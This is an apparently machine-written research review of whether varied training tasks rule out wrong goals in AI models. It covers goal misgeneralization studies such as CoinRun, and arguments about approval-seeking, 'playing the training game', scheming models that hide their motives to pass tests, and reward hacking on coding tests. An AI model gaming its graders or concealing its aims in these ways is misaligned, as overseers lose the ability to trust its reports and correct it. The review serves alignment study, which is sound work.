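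The prompts in the two studies may have differed in kind as well as number. Sanh and colleagues encouraged their 36 contributors to be creative. One prompt is written in the voice of a website administrator who wants to know whether two posts ask the same question and can be merged. Sanh and colleagues think this diversity could explain why extra prompts helped T0 but not FLAN. Neither study tested this explanation by holding the number of prompts fixed and varying only how much they differed.

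Changing the mixture can also improve some tasks while making others worse. Iyer and colleagues varied the share of training that came from each source collection. The proportions they chose raised the score on held-out tasks in the FLAN format from 74.4 to 83.6, with worked examples in the prompt, but cut the score on reasoning tasks from 23.4 to 13.1. When they made step-by-step reasoning 1% of the mixture, several other kinds of held-out task improved too, but some of those gains shrank at higher proportions.

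### Mixing subjects in reinforcement learning

All these studies tuned models to imitate written answers. In reinforcement learning, a model instead learns from its own attempts, and recent work has examined whether the skill it gains in one subject carries over to others.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points in the subjects they were trained on and fell by 1.5 points in others. Results varied widely between models, and six of the 14 got worse even in their training subjects. One model trained on code gained 30 points on code and 39 on mathematics, but lost 25 on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

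Those models differed in their training data, algorithms and settings. To remove some of these differences, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm and settings. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from a single subject, either mathematics, code or general reasoning. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 in other subjects, while the code copy gained 4.2 in code and lost 1.1 in other subjects. Overall, none of the three improved significantly outside the subject it was trained on.

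Hu and colleagues found that the results behind those averages varied by subject. Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on code helped with mathematics, but neither helped with legal, financial or medical questions. Training on these less structured subjects sometimes helped with mathematics and code. Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared ways of reasoning. Mathematics and programming proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting passages. If they are right, even 40,000 mathematics problems are similar to one another, much like the regression tasks from narrow caps in the experiments of Goddard and colleagues.

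Open-ended writing is even further from mathematics. In Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison, models trained on mathematics lagged on everyday chat, while the models that did well had trained on about 7,500 real user requests. Training on every subject that matters is the obvious remedy, but the subjects can then interfere with each other.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OMNI-THINKER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, general-knowledge questions and creative writing. Automatic checks scored the first three, and a language model judged the writing. The researchers first trained a separate model on each subject and measured how its performance on the other subjects changed. They then ordered the subjects from least to most easily forgotten, which put creative writing last. Training in this order beat training on all four at once by 5.2% on average. Accuracy on general-knowledge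 questions was 52.2% with the ordered schedule and 48.8% with the mixed one.

That comparison kept the subjects and graders the same and changed the schedule. The Amazon recipe of Chang and colleagues also leaves open-ended work until the end, but does so to guard against reward hacking. Li and colleagues found that the form of a check also mattered. Models that had to write out the chosen answer to a multiple-choice question did better than models that only picked a letter. The researchers think picking letters encourages guessing and shallow pattern matching.

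In the grid-world study by Seth and colleagues, where agents trained on one task set after another, variety helped agents carry skills over to new sets but later limited what they learned there. Success at the end of the tenth set fell with every increase beyond 16 maps and 16 recipe structures per set. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the agents' memory with a transformer, and again in a physics simulation with millions of possible tasks.

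Practising old tasks alongside new ones did not restore learning on the later sets. Giving each set its own output layer did not help either, and it removed the improvement that variety had produced on earlier sets. Seth and colleagues suspect that the features an agent learns first shape everything it learns afterwards. Li and colleagues' ordered schedule does not contradict this, because it had only four stages and each introduced a different subject.

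### What these curves can show about goals

The instruction-tuning results are good evidence that these models learned more than a separate trick for each task. Wang and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter model on English tasks of kinds that were left out of its instruction tuning. Copying the answer from a worked example scored 28.5 on these tasks. The model scored 30.2 before instruction tuning and 62.0 after it.

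Instructions were an important part of this. Wei and colleagues tuned one version of their model on the same kind of data without the instructions. When they gave it instructions for held-out tasks, it averaged 37.3, against 55.2 for FLAN. Labelling each training input with the name of its dataset raised the average to about 47. The model did better when training had linked a description of the task to the right kind of answer than when it had only given practice on many tasks.

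This looks like a general disposition to follow instructions, at least when they come in a familiar form. A model that Wang and colleagues trained on written definitions scored 45.0 when the test prompts gave definitions, while one trained only on pairs of worked examples scored 22.4 on the same prompts. The second model scored 49.3 when it was given examples. A person who wanted to do whatever the user asked would not need the request phrased in a particular way, so even good performance on new tasks can come from something narrower than the intended goal.

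The harder problem is that an approval-seeking model would also follow instructions. Suppose a held-out task asks whether a film review is positive, and the answer key is correct. A model whose goal is to answer the user's question and one whose goal is to match the key will both try to judge the review accurately. Because the task was held out, the model can't rely on practice with it, but the user's request and the grader's score still favor the same answer.

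The size of the possible difference is easy to bound. Suppose each answer scores 0 or 1, and let *q* be the share of test questions on which the instruction and the grader favour different answers. If two models are equally able and behave identically on all other questions, then

$$|S_{\text{approval}}-S_{\text{intended}}|\le q$$

where each *S* is a model's average score. If the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, a perfectly accurate model with the intended goal scores 98%. An approval-seeking model that could predict all 20 errors would score 100%. The only visible difference would be two points in favour of the wrong goal, and someone who did not know about the errors would take it for greater ability.

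The same bound applies at every task count from 60 to 1,836, so a rising score does not show which goal a model has learned.

The evidence is also limited because the models learned by imitation. Iyer and colleagues, for example, trained their model to predict the words of each reference answer. Training never scored the model's own answers, so it could not discover an unintended way to earn a high score. The nearest equivalent of approval-seeking would be to write whatever the dataset's creators would have written, including their mistakes.

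Wang and colleagues warn that on error-correction tasks, a model can get a high ROUGE-L score by copying the input unchanged, because most of the words already match the corrected version. Training a model to imitate properly corrected sentences doesn't encourage it to copy the mistakes. But if developers used ROUGE-L as the grader in feedback training, the model could try copying, receive a good score and do it more often. Developers couldn't learn how often that happens by increasing the number of imitation tasks from 757 to 1,836.

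The reinforcement-learning studies do use feedback, but they mostly measure success with graders like those used in training. One set of results from Bhaskar and colleagues hints at what such scores can miss. They trained four instruction-tuned models to reason before answering chat requests, using one reward model to score the answers, and also tested them on a separate instruction-following benchmark. The table compares the models before and after reinforcement learning.

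| Starting model | Chat score, before → after | Instruction-following score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 → 35.4 | 17.0 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 → 34.7 | 21.1 → 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.4 → 44.0 | 24.8 → 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.1 → 39.2 | 21.8 → 20.1 |

Chat scores, which also come from judges of answer quality, rose by 16 to 25 points. Instruction-following scores barely changed, and fell slightly in three of the four models, though these small drops could be noise. The results show that a model can become much better at satisfying one kind of judge, on varied requests from real users, without becoming better at following instructions. They don't show that the models were seeking approval. The reward model may have given little weight to the kinds of instruction in the benchmark, and the models may have picked up habits of style that it scored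 highly.

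## How varied training situations rule out wrong goals

Held-out tests reveal little about a model's goal when different goals would score equally well on them, but developers can choose training tasks on which those goals would earn different rewards. Suppose every set of accounts in an assistant's training balanced. An assistant that aims to report accurately and one that always says the books balance would earn the same reward, however many accounts they checked. If the developers added accounts with money missing, along with an accurate answer key, the assistant that always says the books balance would earn less reward, and training would push it to change.

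In the notation of the training objective *J*, where *p<sub>k</sub>* is task *k*'s share of training, the advantage of the right goal over a particular wrong one is

$$J_{\text{right}}-J_{\text{wrong}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\Delta_k$$

Here Δ<sub>*k*</sub> is the average reward that an equally able model loses on task *k* by pursuing the wrong goal. Δ<sub>*k*</sub> is zero for any task on which both goals lead to the same behaviour, so that task adds nothing to the sum. A grader's mistakes can make Δ<sub>*k*</sub> negative.

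When the sum is zero, the right and wrong goals earned the same reward in training, and the model may competently pursue the wrong one in new situations. This failure is called goal misgeneralization.

### A coin that was always in the same place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and earns reward only by collecting a single coin at the far right. Hitting any of the fixed or moving obstacles in between ends the level. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many different ones as they like.

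Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and got to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The result was the same across ten random seeds. Going right had earned full reward in every training level, and it was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin.

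This training was broad in the number of levels, which varied in layout and difficulty, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. Langosco and colleagues argue that some variety is a precondition for goal misgeneralization. An agent trained on only a few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves, so it fails clumsily when the level changes. Varied levels taught these agents to get through almost any level, and they used that skill to reach the right-hand end instead of the coin.

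The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in up to 20% of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and higher percentages increased this further. The number of levels stayed the same, but some of them now rewarded going to the coin rather than going right.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper on the same problem, found that the coin does not have to appear everywhere in training. Agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could also find coins in the rest of it.

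A success rate can make the failure look milder than it is. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original *CoinRun* experiment, their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it was good at avoiding obstacles. They also saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

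The crude program gives a rough estimate of the reward at stake in the 2% experiment. An agent that only goes right misses a randomly placed coin about 45% of the time, so Δ is about 0.45 on those levels and zero on the others. Averaged over all levels, the advantage of the correct goal is about 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009, or less than 1% of the available reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that correcting the agent took very little information. Their company's proprietary algorithm examined 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The agent's 100,000 earlier levels had not settled which goal was right, but a person could choose between them by looking at one typical image of each, because the goals disagreed in these new levels. After further training on the chosen candidate, the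 agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

### Wrong goals that survive some disagreement

Going right and reaching the end wall were both wrong goals that fitted the training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest near the end wall and hardly changed when a coin was present. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The agent's two components had learned different substitutes for the coin.

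In a second game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. The trained agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and made the region larger in steps. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer worked every time. This is possibly because, when the region is small, an agent that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese anyway and loses little reward. Tasks on which two goals lead to different behavior may do little to rule out the wrong goal if an agent pursuing it loses almost no reward.

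A third game rewarded agents for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It had come to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, not just as a means of opening chests. To separate these two goals, the training mazes would have needed spare keys.

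### Keeping only what works everywhere

Researchers who study prediction face a similar problem. A program trained to recognize cows from photographs may learn to recognize grass instead, because most of the cows are standing on it. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is a clue that grass is not what makes something a cow.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this clue into a learning rule. They divide the data into environments, which are sets of examples collected under different conditions. The learner must find a representation Φ of the input, and a predictor *w* that uses it, such that *w* is the best possible predictor in every environment at once:

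$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^{e}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^{e}(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every environment } e$$

where *R<sup>e</sup>* is the error in environment *e*. Ordinary training minimizes the sum without the condition.

One of their experiments is a small example with two environments and one misleading cue. The task is to say whether a handwritten digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label more often than shape did, then reversed the colours in the test.

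| Cue | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Both combined | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

A learner that minimizes total error should follow colour, which would make it right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. In the experiment, a network trained the ordinary way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. The invariance rule excludes colour because a red digit is high 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, so no single estimate is best in both. The best estimate from shape is 75% in both. A network trained with a practical version of the rule scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test.

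If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, the rule would not have excluded it. Arjovsky and colleagues note that splitting one dataset at random has the same problem, because both halves follow the same distribution.

Feedback training resembles ordinary training, since *J* adds up reward across tasks and does not require a strategy to be the best on each. Randomly placed coins still worked in CoinRun without any special rule because reaching the coin always earned the reward, whereas a quarter of the digit labels were wrong and colour matched the wrong labels too. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that when some predictor makes no errors in any environment, ordinary training can find it, though it may need data from a great many environments. Varied tasks should therefore work best when graders are accurate. With unreliable graders, following a misleading cue can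 earn more reward than pursuing the right goal, and adding more tasks graded the same way would not help.

### How many environments it takes

Two environments were enough for one misleading cue. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many a learner needs when there are more. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and a further *d<sub>e</sub>* features have a relation that changes from one environment to the next. The learner has unlimited data from each of *E* environments. If everything is linear, the invariance rule leaves only the reliable features when

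$$E>d_e$$

With fewer environments, the best solution under the rule uses misleading features, and it has a lower training error than the correct one.

Variation in one misleading cue can cancel out variation in another. Suppose cue A points to the right label with strength 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second, while cue B has strengths 3 and 1, with the same amount of noise throughout. A rule that excludes cues whose strength varies would exclude either one alone, but their sum has strength 4 in both environments and so looks reliable. In a third environment where the strengths are 1 and −2, the sum has strength −1 and points to the wrong label. Training on all three environments would exclude every combination of the two cues.

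Each new environment rules out one independent combination of misleading features that a model could use, provided it differs from the earlier environments in a new way. With 100 misleading features and 40 environments, a solution can still use 61 such combinations. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more misleading features than environments. More examples from the same environments do not help, because the result already assumes unlimited examples.

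No such count is available for non-linear models, such as neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can match the correct one on nearly all the training data and still rely on the misleading features in unfamiliar environments. Guaranteeing success would require training environments that roughly cover the space of possible ones. This is a worst-case result, because the proof doesn't show that training would produce such a predictor. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues often found two environments sufficient, and the CoinRun agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of a level learned to find them elsewhere.

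### What an agent learns when its tasks leave the goal open

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated what determines which goal an agent learns when several goals earn the same reward throughout training. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small, computer-generated mazes. An agent rewarded for reaching red crosses might learn to seek red things, crosses, or only red crosses, and nothing in its training distinguishes these goals.

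Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 agents on two objects in sequence, with 3 million steps per stage. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Each agent made 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had been trained to seek. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Excluding near-ties, a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

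Shape usually had more influence than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The preference for shape is not universal. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem.

Goals learned early also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still sought out blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the two objects shared a feature, the first stage also interfered with the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses became more attracted to red, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably, though it made little difference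 when the objects shared no features.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

$$v=\phi\cdot S w$$

where *φ* lists the object's colour and shape, *w* holds the ten numbers, and *S* describes how strongly each feature affects learning and how training on one feature spills over to others. The higher the value, the more likely the agent is to go to the object. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target, 1/*τ*, by changing the numbers as follows:

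$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

The size of the change depends on how far the object's value still is from the target. If an agent already likes red, it gives a red cross some value from the start, so it has less left to learn about crosses.

A simplified version with invented numbers reproduces the main findings. Suppose all features are equally influential, nothing spills over, every value starts at zero, and the target is 2. Training on a red cross divides the 2 equally between red and cross. An agent that already values red at 1 needs only 1 more, which is again divided equally between the two.

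| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both mixed together | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The shape that comes first keeps the higher value. Mixing the tasks removes the effect of order, but red still ends up with the highest value because it is the only feature that both tasks reward. With four red shapes mixed together, red would rise to 1.6 and each shape would fall to 0.4. Adding tasks strengthens whatever they have in common, whether or not the developers intended it.

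Training can weaken the agent's tendency to pursue red only if doing so is sometimes a mistake. Brown and Young trained another 190 agents with a distractor in the maze, an object that earned no reward. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red plus sign, and the agent reaches each 45% of the time and neither 10% of the time. In the simplified model, the push towards crosses is proportional to 0.55, and the push towards red to only 0.10. The two pushes would be equal without the distractor.

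In 87.7% of cases across all 298 agents, again excluding near-ties, the full method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer. It used 57 fitted constants, the same ones for every agent, and its predictions were almost as good for agents left out of the fitting. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3% of cases, so earlier stages clearly matter. But a version that left out the order of the stages was right in 87.1%. Order affects particular pairs of goals but explains little of the overall variation in preferences.

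The study varied which goals the agents were trained on, the order of those goals and whether distractors were present, but no agent had more than two goals, so it does not measure the effect of many tasks. It used one type of network, one kind of maze and one run per agent. The networks started from random parameters, unlike a language model entering feedback training. If early goals persist in language models too, training one skill after another, as Chang and colleagues did, could leave a model with goals from stages its developers consider finished.

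### Choosing tasks on which goals disagree

Developers could deliberately look for informative tasks. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of inferring an expert's goal from demonstrations. Different goals can produce identical behaviour in one environment, and then no number of demonstrations there will distinguish them. Earlier work cited in the paper found that two environments can be enough if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The paper's own method chooses the environment expected to reveal most about what is still uncertain, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives tested. The method infers an existing goal rather than training one into a model, but the same ambiguity arises in training.

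For an assistant, this would mean listing plausible wrong goals and writing tasks on which each would lose reward, such as checking accounts that do not balance for a treasurer who hopes they do. Developers can only do this for wrong goals they have thought of. Variety gives some protection against the others, because a varied set of tasks may happen to include one that separates a wrong goal from the right one. If one task in a thousand would do so for a particular wrong goal, a random set of 1,000 tasks has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a set of 5,000 has a 99% chance. If the two goals agree on every task in the distribution, even a thousand tasks give the model no evidence about which to pursue. Approval-seeking is especially hard to rule out because the grader's approval goes with reward on every task.

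## Why variety may not rule out approval-seeking

The CoinRun researchers could move the coin away from the end wall, and agents that still went to the wall then earned less. Developers can't separate a grader's approval from reward in this way, because the grader's score is the reward. A model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward, and acts on the prediction, does well on any task developers add. In the formula for the right goal's advantage over a wrong one, Δ<sub>*k*</sub> is therefore never positive for such a model. It is zero on tasks where the grader rewards what the developers intended, and negative on tasks where the grader rewards something else.

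Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, built an argument on this fact. She imagines a company that trains one model to do everything a scientist does at a computer, using tasks that include mathematics puzzles, strategy games, software and business advice. People score much of the work, and automatic measures such as game results score the rest. When staff notice bad behaviour, they penalize it and add tasks that tempt the model to repeat it. Cotra expects the model to pass every safety test the staff can devise, while knowingly ignoring what they want whenever that scores better. She calls this "playing the training game", and it is a form of approval-seeking. (She also argues that a powerful enough model of this kind would try to seize control of its rewards, but that is a separate step.)

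Her reasoning depends on four claims:

- Predicting and satisfying graders earns reward on every task, however varied the tasks are.
- Graders sometimes reward the wrong answer, in ways that a model could predict.
- The model understands its own training well enough to make those predictions.
- Training finds the strategy that earns the most reward and strengthens it, even when another strategy earns nearly as much.

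Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs* that developers can train away a wrong goal if it is easy to separate from reward. If a model values satisfying its curiosity, for example, developers can put it in situations where curiosity earns little reward, and training will weaken that goal. They cannot do this to a goal of earning reward. Varied tasks may therefore remove many wrong goals but leave approval-seeking in place.

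Carlsmith compares two engineers at a firm whose performance reviews reward a certain widget design. One wants to build that widget and the other wants a good review, so both build it. He thinks it is natural to take seriously the idea that models will resemble the second engineer, but says nothing in the training procedure guarantees it.

### Where honest answers score worse

To show how graders' mistakes could reward dishonesty, Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. If the model worked out that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would get more reward for hiding or softening the discovery than for reporting it. Modern graders are prone to other mistakes, such as overrating quick fixes that cause harm later and underrating rare disasters and harms spread thinly over many people. A model could score well by making a company's supply chain cheaper to run from day to day,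 even if the supply chain became more likely to fail in a crisis.

In Cotra's view, honesty can get as much reward as approval-seeking only if training contains no situation in which the model could realize that dishonesty would get more. Removing every such situation would only make the rewards equal, so they still wouldn't favour honesty.

Better-informed graders would remove some of these situations. Suppose the model talks to people who believe the Earth is flat, while graders who know better score its honesty. Telling the users what they want to hear would then lose reward. The company could repeat this with a series of ever better-informed graders, hoping the model would learn to always be honest. Cotra replies that the series has to end with the best-informed people the company can hire. The model could act as if those people were grading every answer, and still gain reward from their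 mistakes.

### Twenty errors in a thousand tasks

If graders made no mistakes, whether a model learned honest helpfulness or approval-seeking might depend on which was easier to represent. Carlsmith argues that differences in how easy goals are to represent are probably small. A capable language model already has concepts of honesty, helpfulness and reward, so training only has to direct the model's motivation at an existing concept. If a model had 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about a quadrillion, 50 bits would be enough to give each one a distinct label. At one parameter per bit, choosing one goal over another would require at most about 50 extra parameters, in a model that might have a trillion. Carlsmith made this estimate for a different comparison, to ask how much simpler a goal could be if the model sought reward only as a way to gain power. The same reasoning suggests that honest helpfulness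 and approval-seeking also differ little in simplicity.

The labels don't get longer when developers add tasks. As an invented example, suppose the intended goal takes 50 fewer bits than approval-seeking, the largest advantage Carlsmith's estimate allows. Under the prior that halves a solution's probability for each extra bit, the intended goal starts out about a quadrillion times more probable. Suppose also that the grader makes predictable errors on 2% of tasks, and that a goal's odds halve with each task on which it loses reward.

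With 1,000 tasks, the intended goal loses reward on 20 of them and keeps a lead of 30 bits. The two goals are level at 2,500 tasks, and by 10,000 the intended goal has lost reward on 200 and is 150 bits behind. Carlsmith similarly points out that selection can quickly overcome a head start. If each step of training halved the range of possible goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome odds of 2<sup>100</sup> to one.

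So far the example has assumed a single grader that the model knows well. An approval-seeking model also needs some representation of its graders, and this counts against it when there are many. Including that cost, the intended goal's lead in bits after *n* tasks is

$$L(n)=b+c(n)-\varepsilon n$$

where *b* is the head start of 50 bits, *c*(*n*) is the extra cost of representing the graders, and *ε* is the error rate of 2%. Suppose there is a new grader for every 25 tasks. If the model stores a 10-bit description of each, *c*(*n*) is 400 bits for 1,000 tasks and 4,000 bits for 10,000. If it has a general method for working out the grader from the task in front of it, *c*(*n*) might be 100 bits however many graders there are.

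| Number of tasks | Tasks with grader errors | Lead with one known grader | Lead if the model stores a description of every grader | Lead if it works out each grader from the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 430 | 130 |
| 10,000 | 200 | −150 | 3,850 | −50 |

Using many different graders protects the intended goal if the model has to learn separately what each one approves of. If the model can instead infer this during a task, it only has to learn one general skill, however many graders there are. Grading errors reward approval-seeking over the intended goal, so enough of them will outweigh the added difficulty of learning that skill. Training favoured shared rules over local heuristics for a similar reason, since a model can learn one rule and reuse it across tasks.

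The example also assumes that each new task adds more training attempts. If developers instead spread a fixed number of attempts over more tasks, the number misgraded stays at 2% of that total, so the pressure towards approval-seeking doesn't grow. The average difference in reward is 0.02 in both cases. That is small, but in CoinRun an average difference of less than 0.01 was enough to make agents much more likely to go for the coin.

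The number of distinct errors could still matter for a fixed amount of training, because a model could keep the intended goal and memorize the exceptions. At 5 bits each, 20 exceptions take 100 bits, less than the 150 extra bits for approval-seeking in the last column, but 200 exceptions take 1,000 bits. If the errors all have one cause, such as a grader's preference for long answers, the model can fit them all by learning a single bad habit, without representing graders.

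### When the model is unsure who is grading

Developers could use varied graders to make their errors hard to predict as well as hard to represent. Cotra considers training with people who have different beliefs and biases, or having the model talk to a Democrat while a Republican scores its answers. The hope is that the graders' errors would cancel out and leave honesty as the only strategy that works with all of them. She agrees that this uncertainty would often make the model behave more honestly.

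That could happen without any change in its goal. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and the grader rewards exactly one of them. Giving the wrong answer raises the model's expected score only when the model thinks the grader is more likely than not to prefer that answer. If the grader errs on 2% of tasks, an approval-seeking model with no clue which ones would always give the right answer. It would start to behave differently from a model with the intended goal only when it found a clue.

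Trying to spot errors can also backfire. If each answer scores 0 or 1 and the two models are otherwise equally able, the difference in their average reward is

$$J_{\text{approval}}-J_{\text{intended}}=\varepsilon h-(1-\varepsilon)m$$

where *h* is the share of the grader's errors that the approval-seeking model spots, and *m* is the share of correctly graded tasks on which it wrongly expects an error. If it spots half the errors at a 2% error rate, it loses its advantage once *m* exceeds about 1%. A model that is too suspicious of its graders would therefore earn less than an honest one, and training would push it to become either more honest or better at judging graders.

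Cotra expects capable models to get better at judging who will grade a task and whether it is a trap, perhaps by looking for signs of each. Some tactics, such as flattery, also work on almost anyone. Recent observations suggest that models understand their training well enough to attempt such judgments. Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, reports that models doing programming tasks reason about a literal grader, search for one, and consider which graders are likely for different kinds of task. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasons at great length about the real purpose of its environment, including what its makers would want it to think they want. Such reasoning could support almost any conclusion, though, so it doesn't show that the model predicts graders accurately enough to benefit.

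Cotra also thinks that more diverse training could make the problem worse. On a narrow set of tasks, developers might be able to ensure that a simple habit of being helpful and honest always earns the highest reward. On a very diverse set with many tricky cases, simple habits fail more often, and a model does better by working out how to get the most reward in each case. *Physics of RL* expresses a similar idea in equations, with a critical level of diversity above which training favors reward-seeking.

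### Motives that lead to their own reinforcement

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) explains more generally why a motive gains influence over an AI model's behaviour. In their account, a motive gains influence to the extent that the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it. They apply this idea by drawing a causal diagram that runs from the AI model's actions to its reward, and from reward to each motive's influence after training.

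In their main example, a programming model's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. A model that wants only to pass the correct tests earns less than the maximum reward, because it neglects the faulty tests and the reward model. A model that wants reward itself earns the maximum. So does one with several narrower motives, if each has the right strength in the right situations. A model with a long-term aim, such as gaining power, can also earn the maximum if it sees reward as a way to keep its influence. Carlsmith calls this type a schemer.

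High reward alone therefore doesn't favour approval-seeking over the other two, but variety may count against the bundle of narrow habits. When a model meets a new kind of task, it has no suitable habit yet. If it can still work out which action will score well, training strengthens the general motive that led it to do so. A general motive can gain strength on every task, while a narrow one gains only on its own. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, this requires that strengthening the motive in one environment also strengthens it in others. The same comment suggests that thinking explicitly about reward could help a model discover good strategies sooner.

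Mallen and Shlegeris consider both a model's starting tendencies and the tests that developers run before releasing it. The tests can remove an approval-seeking model that cheats openly, but they could also favour one that hides its motives well enough to pass.

### Reward can shape habits without becoming a goal

Turner objects to the claim that training strengthens a motive to get reward because that motive would earn the most reward. As his rubbish example illustrated, the habits that reward strengthens need not be about reward. Suppose an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, but most people want things such as food and friendship for their own sake.

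He adds that a reward has no effect on an agent that never gets it, just as someone who never tries a drug will not become addicted. An agent that has learned to care about clearing rubbish might also avoid its reward button, because pressing it could change what the agent cares about and leave the rubbish uncleared.

This reply is weakest for broadly trained language models, as Turner partly acknowledged in 2022. He wrote that training on a broad range of tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, might reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks, while each task's own habits would be reinforced only in that task. He also noted that he had not analysed agents that start as pretrained language models. He has since said that such models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He now considers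 a reward-optimizing model more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one unprompted.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a model that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Approval-seeking is a weaker condition, and models could routinely meet it even if none of them valued reward for its own sake.

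Turner has said his prediction would be proved wrong if a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and not instructed to maximize reward, chose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time on a wide variety of tasks. The model would also have to act on the signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. To test the weaker claim about approval-seeking, researchers would instead need to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

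### What cheating on tests can show

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test outputs directly into their code. Many people took this as evidence that reward had become the models' goal. Turner argues that the models had instead found an unintended way to complete the task as specified, which is different from pursuing the reward signal. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

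This reply is an objection to one kind of evidence for the theory, not to the theory itself. Højmark and colleagues count models' stated intentions to reward hack as consistent with their hypothesis that reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking. Turner thinks even explicit talk of "reward" in a model's reasoning is ambiguous. The model could be using the word loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or treating reward as a means to something else.

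A model's goal may also fall between the two. A model such as o3 may be trying to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with the tests, which is closer to what earns reward than to what the user wants. It might not otherwise pursue the reward signal.

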